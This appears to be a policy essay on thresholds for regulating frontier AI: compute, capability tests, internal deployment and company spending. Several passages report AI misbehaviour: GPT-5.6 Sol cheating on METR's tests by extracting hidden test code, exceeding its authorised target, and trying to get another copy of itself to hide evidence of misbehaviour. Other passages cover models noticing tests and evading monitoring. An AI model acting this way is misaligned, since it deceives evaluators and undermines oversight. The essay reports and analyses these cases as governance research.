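Suppose a chatbot uses the 40-billion-parameter model to give a billion answers a day, each 500 tokens long. Not counting the text it reads, the service uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP a day and reaches 10^25 in 250 days. Someone else runs the 400-billion-parameter model on one difficult security problem, making a hundred attempts of 10 million tokens each. That task takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 2% of the chatbot's daily total but 20 million times as much as one of its answers.

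| Quantity | Risk it tracks | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per task | How far someone is pushing a model's ability | Long, harmless jobs, such as summarising an archive | A very capable model that answers quickly |
| Total running compute of a service | How many people a failure could reach | A popular chatbot with modest abilities | One dangerous use by one customer |
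| Number of copies running | How much work an organisation can do without people, and how much it has to supervise | Thousands of small models sorting email | A few copies of a very capable model |

If a law added a service's total running compute to the training total, a modest chatbot would eventually have the same duties as a frontier model just because many people used it. A new and more dangerous model would start with a low total. Total use is more helpful for deciding how urgently a known fault needs fixing.

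Compute per task comes closest to measuring ability, but a regulator would have to define a task. A developer could split one long investigation into a thousand short requests, each well below any limit. Compute per task also understates the ability of efficient models, so a weak model that writes long answers would look more capable than a strong one that answers briefly.

Copies are just as hard to define. One set of chips usually serves many requests together, and an agent may start others or sit idle while it waits for a program to finish. Still, the number of copies indicates how much labour a company can suddenly call on, which a training total doesn't. The 16,384 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B performed about 6.5 × 10^18 operations a second at 40% utilisation. A model with 200 billion active parameters, writing 50 tokens a second, needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second,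 so the same cluster could in theory run more than 300,000 copies. The practical number is much lower, because agents also have to read a great deal and chips usually work less efficiently when writing text than when training. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster could still run about 32,000 copies.

### What developers, cloud companies and chips can record

Samar Ansari, of the University of Chester, examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and checked them against the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He found that fifteen, including four of the six monitoring methods, already have a technical basis in commercial products. Companies can already record the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning, along with the account that sent the request and the region where it was processed. He estimates that classifying work by which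 parts of a mixture-of-experts model it activates is two or three years away. He rates monitoring the energy each request uses as speculative, since none of the companies offers it.

His earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, covers what cloud companies and chips can add.

| Who or what holds the record | What it can record now | What it can't yet establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, or the service that sells its model | Tokens read, written and spent on reasoning; account; service region | Energy used by each request |
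| Cloud provider | Chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic | Work done in a developer's own data centre or spread across several providers |
| Chip | Operation counts, through debugging counters on chips such as Nvidia's H100 | Counts that the owner can't tamper with |

Cloud providers may be able to tell training from other work. Classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. According to an estimate the paper cites, tamper-resistant counters on chips need another 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful.

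A regulator also can't convert token records into FLOP without knowing how many parameters the model uses for each token, which many developers keep secret. Two services could each report 10 trillion tokens and differ a hundredfold in computation. For most purposes, it would probably be easier to ask the developer for both token counts and estimated FLOP than to calculate one from the other.

Ansari qualifies the term "deployable." A company's billing system can supply a number, but the number is reliable only if the company is honest. No method in his taxonomy is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. The region records show where a service admitted and routed a request, which may not be where the chips processed it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. The ratings also depend partly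 on judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

The evidence covers commercial services, so it is less informative about people who run open models on their own machines or about a developer's own staff. Developers presumably keep similar records of their internal agents, but an inspector would have no customer bills to check those records against.

### Models that stay inside the company

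A developer may use its best model for months before anyone outside the company can. During that time the model can write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Someone could also steal the model, or it could do damage by itself if it evaded the company's controls.

The EU AI Act focuses on models placed on the market, so it is unclear whether it covers models a developer runs only internally. As with an unreleased teacher model, the question is whether a product sold to others depends on them. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but he finds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to inference. Research agents are a difficult case because a regulator could argue that agents writing the code for a commercial model are essential to that product, while the company could claim the exclusion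 for research and development before release.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer above the act's revenue threshold to explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

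SB 53 therefore covers a model that never goes on sale, which is clearly better than relying on an argument about what counts as the market. But the developer can write the assessment it requires without giving the number of agents, the tokens they use or the longest task they may attempt. A company could also run a hundred thousand copies of a model just below the 10^26 threshold without having to report on them.

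In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the speed-up came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. A regime that waited for each model's release would have learned about them after they had begun to change the company's work.

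### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its internal use of Claude and said it would update them regularly. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform alone. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

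"Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of AI involvement, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large pieces of work under close direction. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research work at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

The index has several weaknesses. Anthropic chose which work to measure, and its own models rated that work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method for other developers to follow. Without one, if a second company published a figure of 40%, nobody could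 tell whether it was ahead or had classified its tasks more generously.

A percentage also hides changes in the amount of work. Suppose people at a company complete 100 tasks a month, and agents then take on 35 minor tasks that nobody had bothered with. The agents now lead 26% of the work, although people do as much as before. The figure would look the same if agents had instead taken over a quarter of the important experiments.

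The number of agents is easier to interpret as a measure of supervision. Anthropic said that a monitor checks all the agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand, and sent about 50 to human reviewers. If those figures describe the same set of transcripts, the agents produced 50 to 100 million a week, and people reviewed roughly one in 1 to 2 million through this system.

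Anthropic also reported that, during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and about 12% of its compute for research driven by AI. The company called these estimates conservative and warned that some safety research needs a lot of staff time but very few chips. One week is also a short sample, especially if a single large job could change the share.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check, though readers can follow only part of it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this speedup and attributed most of the speedup to AI. Staff using the strongest internal model said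 they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason to keep self-reports out of a legal threshold. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may really finish individual tasks much faster while experiments still wait for chips. The figure of 12 came partly from informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that the company counted a missing response as a "no".

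Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a public account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator who can keep it confidential.

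Access also affects whether anyone can challenge the company's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the 26% figure could not have reached either judgment.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks show what a model can do, but showing how much it speeds up AI development takes evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that such evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. If the law required companies to report a few figures in a common format, those figures would at least be comparable, even if each company still produced its own.

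### Whether training compute is still enough as a first filter

One argument for keeping training compute as the first filter is that running a weak model longer has limits. Repeated attempts don't help when a model never succeeds, and each further gain in accuracy takes many times more compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that developers of earlier language models did better to use compute to produce good outputs than to produce more poor ones. If strong models gain the most from extra running time, a training threshold will tend to select the models for which running time matters most. Ansari thinks thresholds are inadequate by themselves but would still keep them as a first screen.

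Those limits have loosened, however. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point to better base models, longer working memory and steadier reasoning, which all make extra running time more productive. People also now give models more tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% during 2025, largely without larger training runs. Some of that gain came from new reinforcement learning, not from extra running time.

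Given this evidence, the training threshold is still a fairly good way to choose which models to examine first. Leading developers already train far above 10^25 FLOP, and they are also the companies with enough chips to run thousands of agents. The threshold is much less useful for deciding when to examine a model again, because a developer can test a model with one running budget, then give it a hundred times more or start 30,000 copies, without changing the training total.

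Regulators could address much of this by asking developers above the threshold to report the most compute they allow for a single task and roughly how many agents they run internally. Developers can get both figures from the kinds of records they already keep, without new chips. It is harder to deal with someone who is willing to run a model below the threshold at length. That person is most likely to succeed at tasks where a correct answer is easy to verify, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software, because they can test every attempt and need only one to work, even if the model fails 99 times out of 100.

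## Capability tests as the measure

The main attraction of capability evaluations is that they test for a skill itself, so a regulator doesn't need to know how the model got it. A working software attack does the same damage whether the model that wrote it got its skill from a huge training run, from a teacher model or from a hundred tries at the problem. This answers most of the complaints about compute, because a regulator can give the same test to a student model trained with very little compute, a lightly fine-tuned copy of another company's model and a small model running for hours.

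The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2025) told a California working group on frontier models that a good definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. Capability tests are flexible because a regulator can replace an old test with a new one. Like Heim and Koessler, LawAI would still use compute as the first filter and evaluations as a complement.

### A test needs a trained model

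Capability tests need a model to test, so duties that begin before or during training need some other trigger. A developer can test saved versions partway through training, but a model usually does worse before post-training than after it, so a low score at that stage is only weak evidence that the finished model will score low. The developer can also extrapolate from its previous model, but this gives only a forecast.

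Testing a finished model is more accurate but happens late. Under an American scheme set up in 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that officials wanted models as close to ready for launch as possible. By that point, the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

Testing every model thoroughly would also be expensive. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test) of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each run cost about $17,000 to $50,000. That is a large sum compared with the roughly $70,000 it costs to train a model at the EU's lower threshold. Such a model would be cheaper to run than Astra, but it would need more than one test.

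### How the EU combines compute and ability

The EU's AI Act uses compute for an early decision about whether a model poses systemic risk, but the final decision depends on the model's capabilities. The legal test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, calls for evaluating them with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score.

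A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that it does. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties apply. A provider making this argument benefits from low capability scores, so it has a reason to test its own model less rigorously.

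A model below 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the official recital, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the Commission should base this decision on an overall assessment of a list of criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of that list, begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria are results on benchmarks and other evaluations (including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use), its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The Commission presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market because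 of its reach.

Only one of those seven criteria directly concerns what a model can do. Three describe what went into it, and two describe how many people use it. This mix lets the Commission include a small model with a huge number of users, or an unusually capable one that took little compute to train. It also makes the outcome hard for a provider to predict, since the annex does not weight the criteria.

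The Commission may also struggle to find the models it should examine. A provider whose model falls below 10^25 FLOP has to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, but it doesn't have to announce that the model did surprisingly well on a test of dangerous capabilities. Unless someone outside the company notices, the Commission has little reason to request the documentation.

A provider can ask for reassessment six months after a designation if it gives new and detailed reasons, and can try again six months after a refusal. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, leaving out confidential information. Readers can check a claim that the Commission has designated a particular model against this list or the decision itself. People writing unofficial accounts can easily mistake a model that passed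 the 10^25 threshold for one that the Commission designated, because the duties are the same.

### What counts as success

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It works out how long each of more than 100 software tasks takes a skilled person, then gives the tasks to the model. In June 2026, it tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

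METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

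| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and its highest was nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The middle estimate, which leaves the cheating out, has a wide interval because the exclusion left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, Sol would fall below it on METR's standard method and above it on either of the others.

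How a test should score cheating depends on which ability the regulator is worried about. A company that wants to automate its research gains nothing from a program that passes by stealing the answer, so it makes sense for a test of research ability to count cheating as failure. But breaking into hidden files is close to what a hacking test is meant to measure, and counting it as failure there could give a lower score to the program that is better at hacking.

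METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. This was probably the right way to use the evidence, but it relied on expert judgment, and a regulator applying a legal threshold in hours would have had no reliable number to compare against it. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a tester could unintentionally change the result.

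### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing it each new situation and carrying out its moves. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward any notes it saved. The Provider Adapter used features OpenAI had designed for the model. These kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to fit in its working memory.

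| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most people quote the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, although these come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is a little under 36 percentage points. A 50% threshold would cover Astra at every setting with the Provider Adapter, but at only three of six with the Standard harness.

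With the Standard harness, the run with the best score was also the cheapest, at about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning effort was the most expensive, at almost $50,000. Astra presumably wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. A regulator who gave every model the same budget to keep the test fair might therefore learn less than expected about how fully the test had drawn out each model's abilities.

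ARC Prize reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter result seems more useful for a safety rule, since users, including criminals, will choose whichever setup works best. A rule that compares each model with the current leaders, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does, also needs something like the Standard result.

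Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Under the same conditions, Astra therefore scored about 8 times as high as Sol, not the 13 times implied by the reported figures.

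ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a setup that let the model write and run its own programs. Astra built navigation and combat solvers for one maze game, and in longer runs it wrote small software libraries. ARC Prize cautions that such results measure the model and its tools together, and that the people who set the human baseline had no comparable tools. These caveats matter less to a regulator than to a scientist studying intelligence, because users can also give a model tools.

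### Attempts and safeguards

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does, Astra succeeded on 99.2% of tasks within four attempts, according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's figures. If the attempts on each task were independent, its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 70%, if every task were equally hard, to 99%, if Astra nearly always solved most tasks and nearly always failed a few. The four-attempt score is more informative when an attacker can retry freely, but the first attempt is what counts if a single failure would set off an alarm.

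Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests or block its answers. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary customer can get from the model, while tests without them show what someone could get by stealing the model or finding a way around the safeguards. METR received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version without safeguards. For a model with downloadable parameters, the version without safeguards is the relevant one to test, because anyone with some skill can remove them.

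OpenAI's announcement of Astra shows why testers have to state this condition. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra. The test measures what a model tends to do, which can change while its abilities stay the same. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to read 0% as evidence that Astra couldn't attack an unauthorised target.

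### Who sets the line and who judges

A test of one dangerous ability is the metric most closely tied to the harm a regulator wants to prevent, but the result depends on which test the regulator chooses. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both tests of security skills, according to Willison's summary of OpenAI's own figures. A 50% threshold would therefore cover Astra if regulators used ExploitBench but not if they used ExploitGym.

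Broad indices are less sensitive to the choice of any one test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score and is useful for tracking progress or identifying the most advanced models. It is a poor guide to particular dangers, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of a subject such as virology. A specialised chemistry model may have no score at all.

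Developers have written their own thresholds, which describe abilities in words. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by being able to use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

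| Measure | What it describes | Who sets the line | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and similar tests | Success at one kind of dangerous task | Nobody, unless a rule adopts the test | Whoever runs it, often the developer |
| Epoch AI's index | General ability across many benchmarks | Nobody | Epoch AI calculates the score |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | Attacks on well-defended systems without human help | OpenAI | OpenAI |
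| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| The EU's "high-impact capabilities" | Abilities matching the most advanced models | EU legislators | The provider, subject to the Commission |

A written description lets a company weigh evidence that no single test captures, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements may be true, since a model could help with a known weapon but not a novel one. However, an outsider without the underlying tests can't tell how close the decision was.

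A company that declares its own model dangerous takes on extra work and perhaps loses sales, so it has a reason to read its definitions narrowly. OpenAI nevertheless announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level. This is decent evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own threshold against its commercial interest. It is weaker evidence of what a company will do in a borderline case, because Astra's scores on some security tests would have made a lower classification hard to defend.

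### Reasons to want a low score

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out everything a model can do, and doing it badly is the easiest way to get a low score. In July 2026, OpenAI wondered why Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to two settings that had been off, one that retains past reasoning and one that condenses long conversations. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The same two features later helped Astra.

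A developer who wanted a low score could leave such settings off during the test and switch them on for customers. The developer would lose nothing by doing this, so Heim and Koessler's argument that evasion is self-limiting hardly applies to tests.

Honest testers can make the same mistake. OpenAI published its finding about a month after it previewed Sol, so even the model's developer may have needed a while to work out what had gone wrong. A government tester with 30 days and less experience of the model could easily miss a similar problem. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to investigate a disappointing score on a famous reasoning benchmark, but little reason to investigate one on a test of weapon-making.

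A regulator could require developers to test with at least the settings and tools they sell or advertise. An inspector could then compare the safety report with the company's marketing, where it wants to show high scores. ARC Prize's paired results show that testing a model with two harnesses is practical, but not that either harness brings out everything the model can do. A cautious regulator would therefore also set the threshold well below the level that worries it. That margin has to be large because two settings can triple a score.

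Developers can also train models specifically for the test. Practising on published questions raises a model's score without adding much general ability, which makes rankings less reliable. When the test measures dangerous abilities, a developer might instead want a low score and train the model to refuse or fail questions that resemble the test, while it still helps people who phrase their requests differently.

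The usual way to stop developers from training models on test questions is to keep the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Secrecy does not stop developers from training on similar questions, and if the tester reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions. The platform dates only from July 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works.

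### Results that stay private and models that notice the test

An accurate test is of no use if the developer can suppress the result. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

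Outside auditors are the most common proposal. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Its commitments include risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. A company that chooses and pays its auditor still has some influence over it, and the accord provides no legal penalty for ignoring a bad audit. An auditor with a statutory right to publish its findings, or at least to report them to a regulator, would solve more of the problem.

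A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR saw substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was so easy to see. It could become more worried if a later model misbehaves much less, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour better.

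METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helps only while that reasoning reflects the model's actual thinking, so METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against it, since such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. METR also praises OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model, where incidents occurred outside any test. But METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring. To determine that, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

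Almost all these problems push scores for dangerous abilities down. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, unless it found the answers somewhere, but a low score might only mean that the tester or the model didn't try hard enough. Tests are therefore more reliable for adding a model to a regime than for releasing one from it. This is something of a problem for the EU's arrangement, because a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will most naturally offer low scores as evidence for an exception.

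Tests also become less useful as models improve. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Astra had effectively reached the top score by September. Once several models score close to 100% on a test, as Astra does on ExploitBench, it can no longer show which is more dangerous. METR already considers its tasks unreliable at the longest horizon it calculated for Sol.

### An official's judgment in place of a number

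Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, national security agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order itself doesn't contain a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

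Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly.

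The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the meaning of "advanced cyber capabilities" to emerge from the classified process. Officials briefed companies on the finished framework in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the briefing reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but that the last two criteria weren't clearly defined. A month later, a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting described the government's approach as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things the public didn't know.

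Under this approach, developers can't easily train to a test they have never seen, and officials can respond to a new kind of attack without waiting for a legislature. The journalist behind Semafor's *View* also defends the secrecy, arguing that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable argument for classifying the test questions. It is a weaker argument for a secret rule about who is covered, because knowing that a model is covered wouldn't help anyone attack a computer.

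Critics worry more about how officials will use so much discretion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

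The Center is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, but its account rests mainly on public events and OpenAI's own statements. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These events show that a company can face heavy pressure without any published threshold. They aren't evidence of how the NSA's benchmarks work, because the government acted before the framework was finished and used export controls, a separate power.

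The reported definition excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), considers this natural because a voluntary American scheme was never going to reach advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. But a developer can't recall an open model or restore its safeguards after release, so only a review before release could change much. The exclusion is harder to defend for American companies, which publish open models too. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to such models.

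The NSA director also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision with the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, though they rely on the Defense Department for contracts. Their work would take extra time, which could be awkward in a 30-day review.

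*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds at which its rules applied but kept its methods of assessment classified. It could likewise keep its AI benchmarks secret and publish a simple screen, based on either compute or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. A capability screen would need a public test, which would bring the usual problems of elicitation and practice. A compute screen would be easier to apply, but it would return the United States to the EU's starting point, where officials use a count of operations to decide which models to look at first.

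## Revenue and research spending as measures of the developer

Compute totals and capability tests both describe a model, so a regulator who uses either has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes avoiding that decision by regulating the company instead. A business would take on duties once it spent enough on AI, whatever it was training. This is what Dean Ball, whose case against compute thresholds came up earlier, would put in their place.

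Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only work on general-purpose models, and that work must aim to match or surpass ordinary human reasoning across many tasks. This excludes an insurer's software for sorting claims, no matter how much it costs. They offer the wording and the figure as illustrations.

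### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, so much of banking law applies to the institution.

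Some of the risks an AI developer poses have little to do with any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire a saboteur without checking his background. It might own a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Reviewers could find little wrong with either model alone, although the two together would be dangerous.

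Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. If a law requires a disclosure with every new model, someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned version or a combination of two old models qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions in between.

These arguments support company-wide duties better than a spending threshold. A law could use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies it covers, and then regulate their security, hiring and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say such a law could be a sensible intermediate step.

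They give three narrower arguments for the spending threshold. First, OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI anyway. Second, they expect the group of leading companies, five to ten in the United States, to change much more slowly than the models do, so legislators would need to update the rules less often. Third, if duties began only when a developer found a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one, whereas a company over a spending threshold has the same duties whatever it finds.

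Spending is also harder to split than a training run, because work that a developer moves out of a compute total still has a cost, which usually appears in the same company's accounts.

### The small laboratory and the large, ordinary one

Ball and Ramakrishnan take particularly seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. Companies with modest budgets would then have such models too, and a $1 billion threshold would miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They would still keep the rules for the biggest developers, because those companies would continue to produce the most advanced systems.

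At Heim and Koessler's rate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. A company with a research budget of $200 million, a fifth of what the sample statute requires, could therefore already train a frontier model as the states define one.

The opposite error, covering a company whose models are unimpressive, is less worrying. Suppose a phone maker spends $1.2 billion a year on a general-purpose assistant that stays mediocre. The company would be covered, and a wasteful company would generally look more important than an efficient one with the same results. But the $4 million compliance team from the earlier example would cost only about 0.3% of that budget, and the regulator would lose some time reading uninformative reports. A licensing requirement would be harder to justify for such a company.

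### Four kinds of money

Legislators can measure a developer by any of several financial figures, but each works poorly for at least one kind of developer.

| Measure | What it shows | A developer it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Whether the company can afford the duties | A well-funded laboratory without sales |
| AI revenue | The commercial scale of its AI | A conglomerate that bundles AI with other products |
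| AI research spending | The effort going into new models | A state-backed developer that gets its inputs free |
| Total compute spending | Capacity to train and run models | A non-profit using donated chips |

Total revenue is the easiest to audit, but a laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing records zero.

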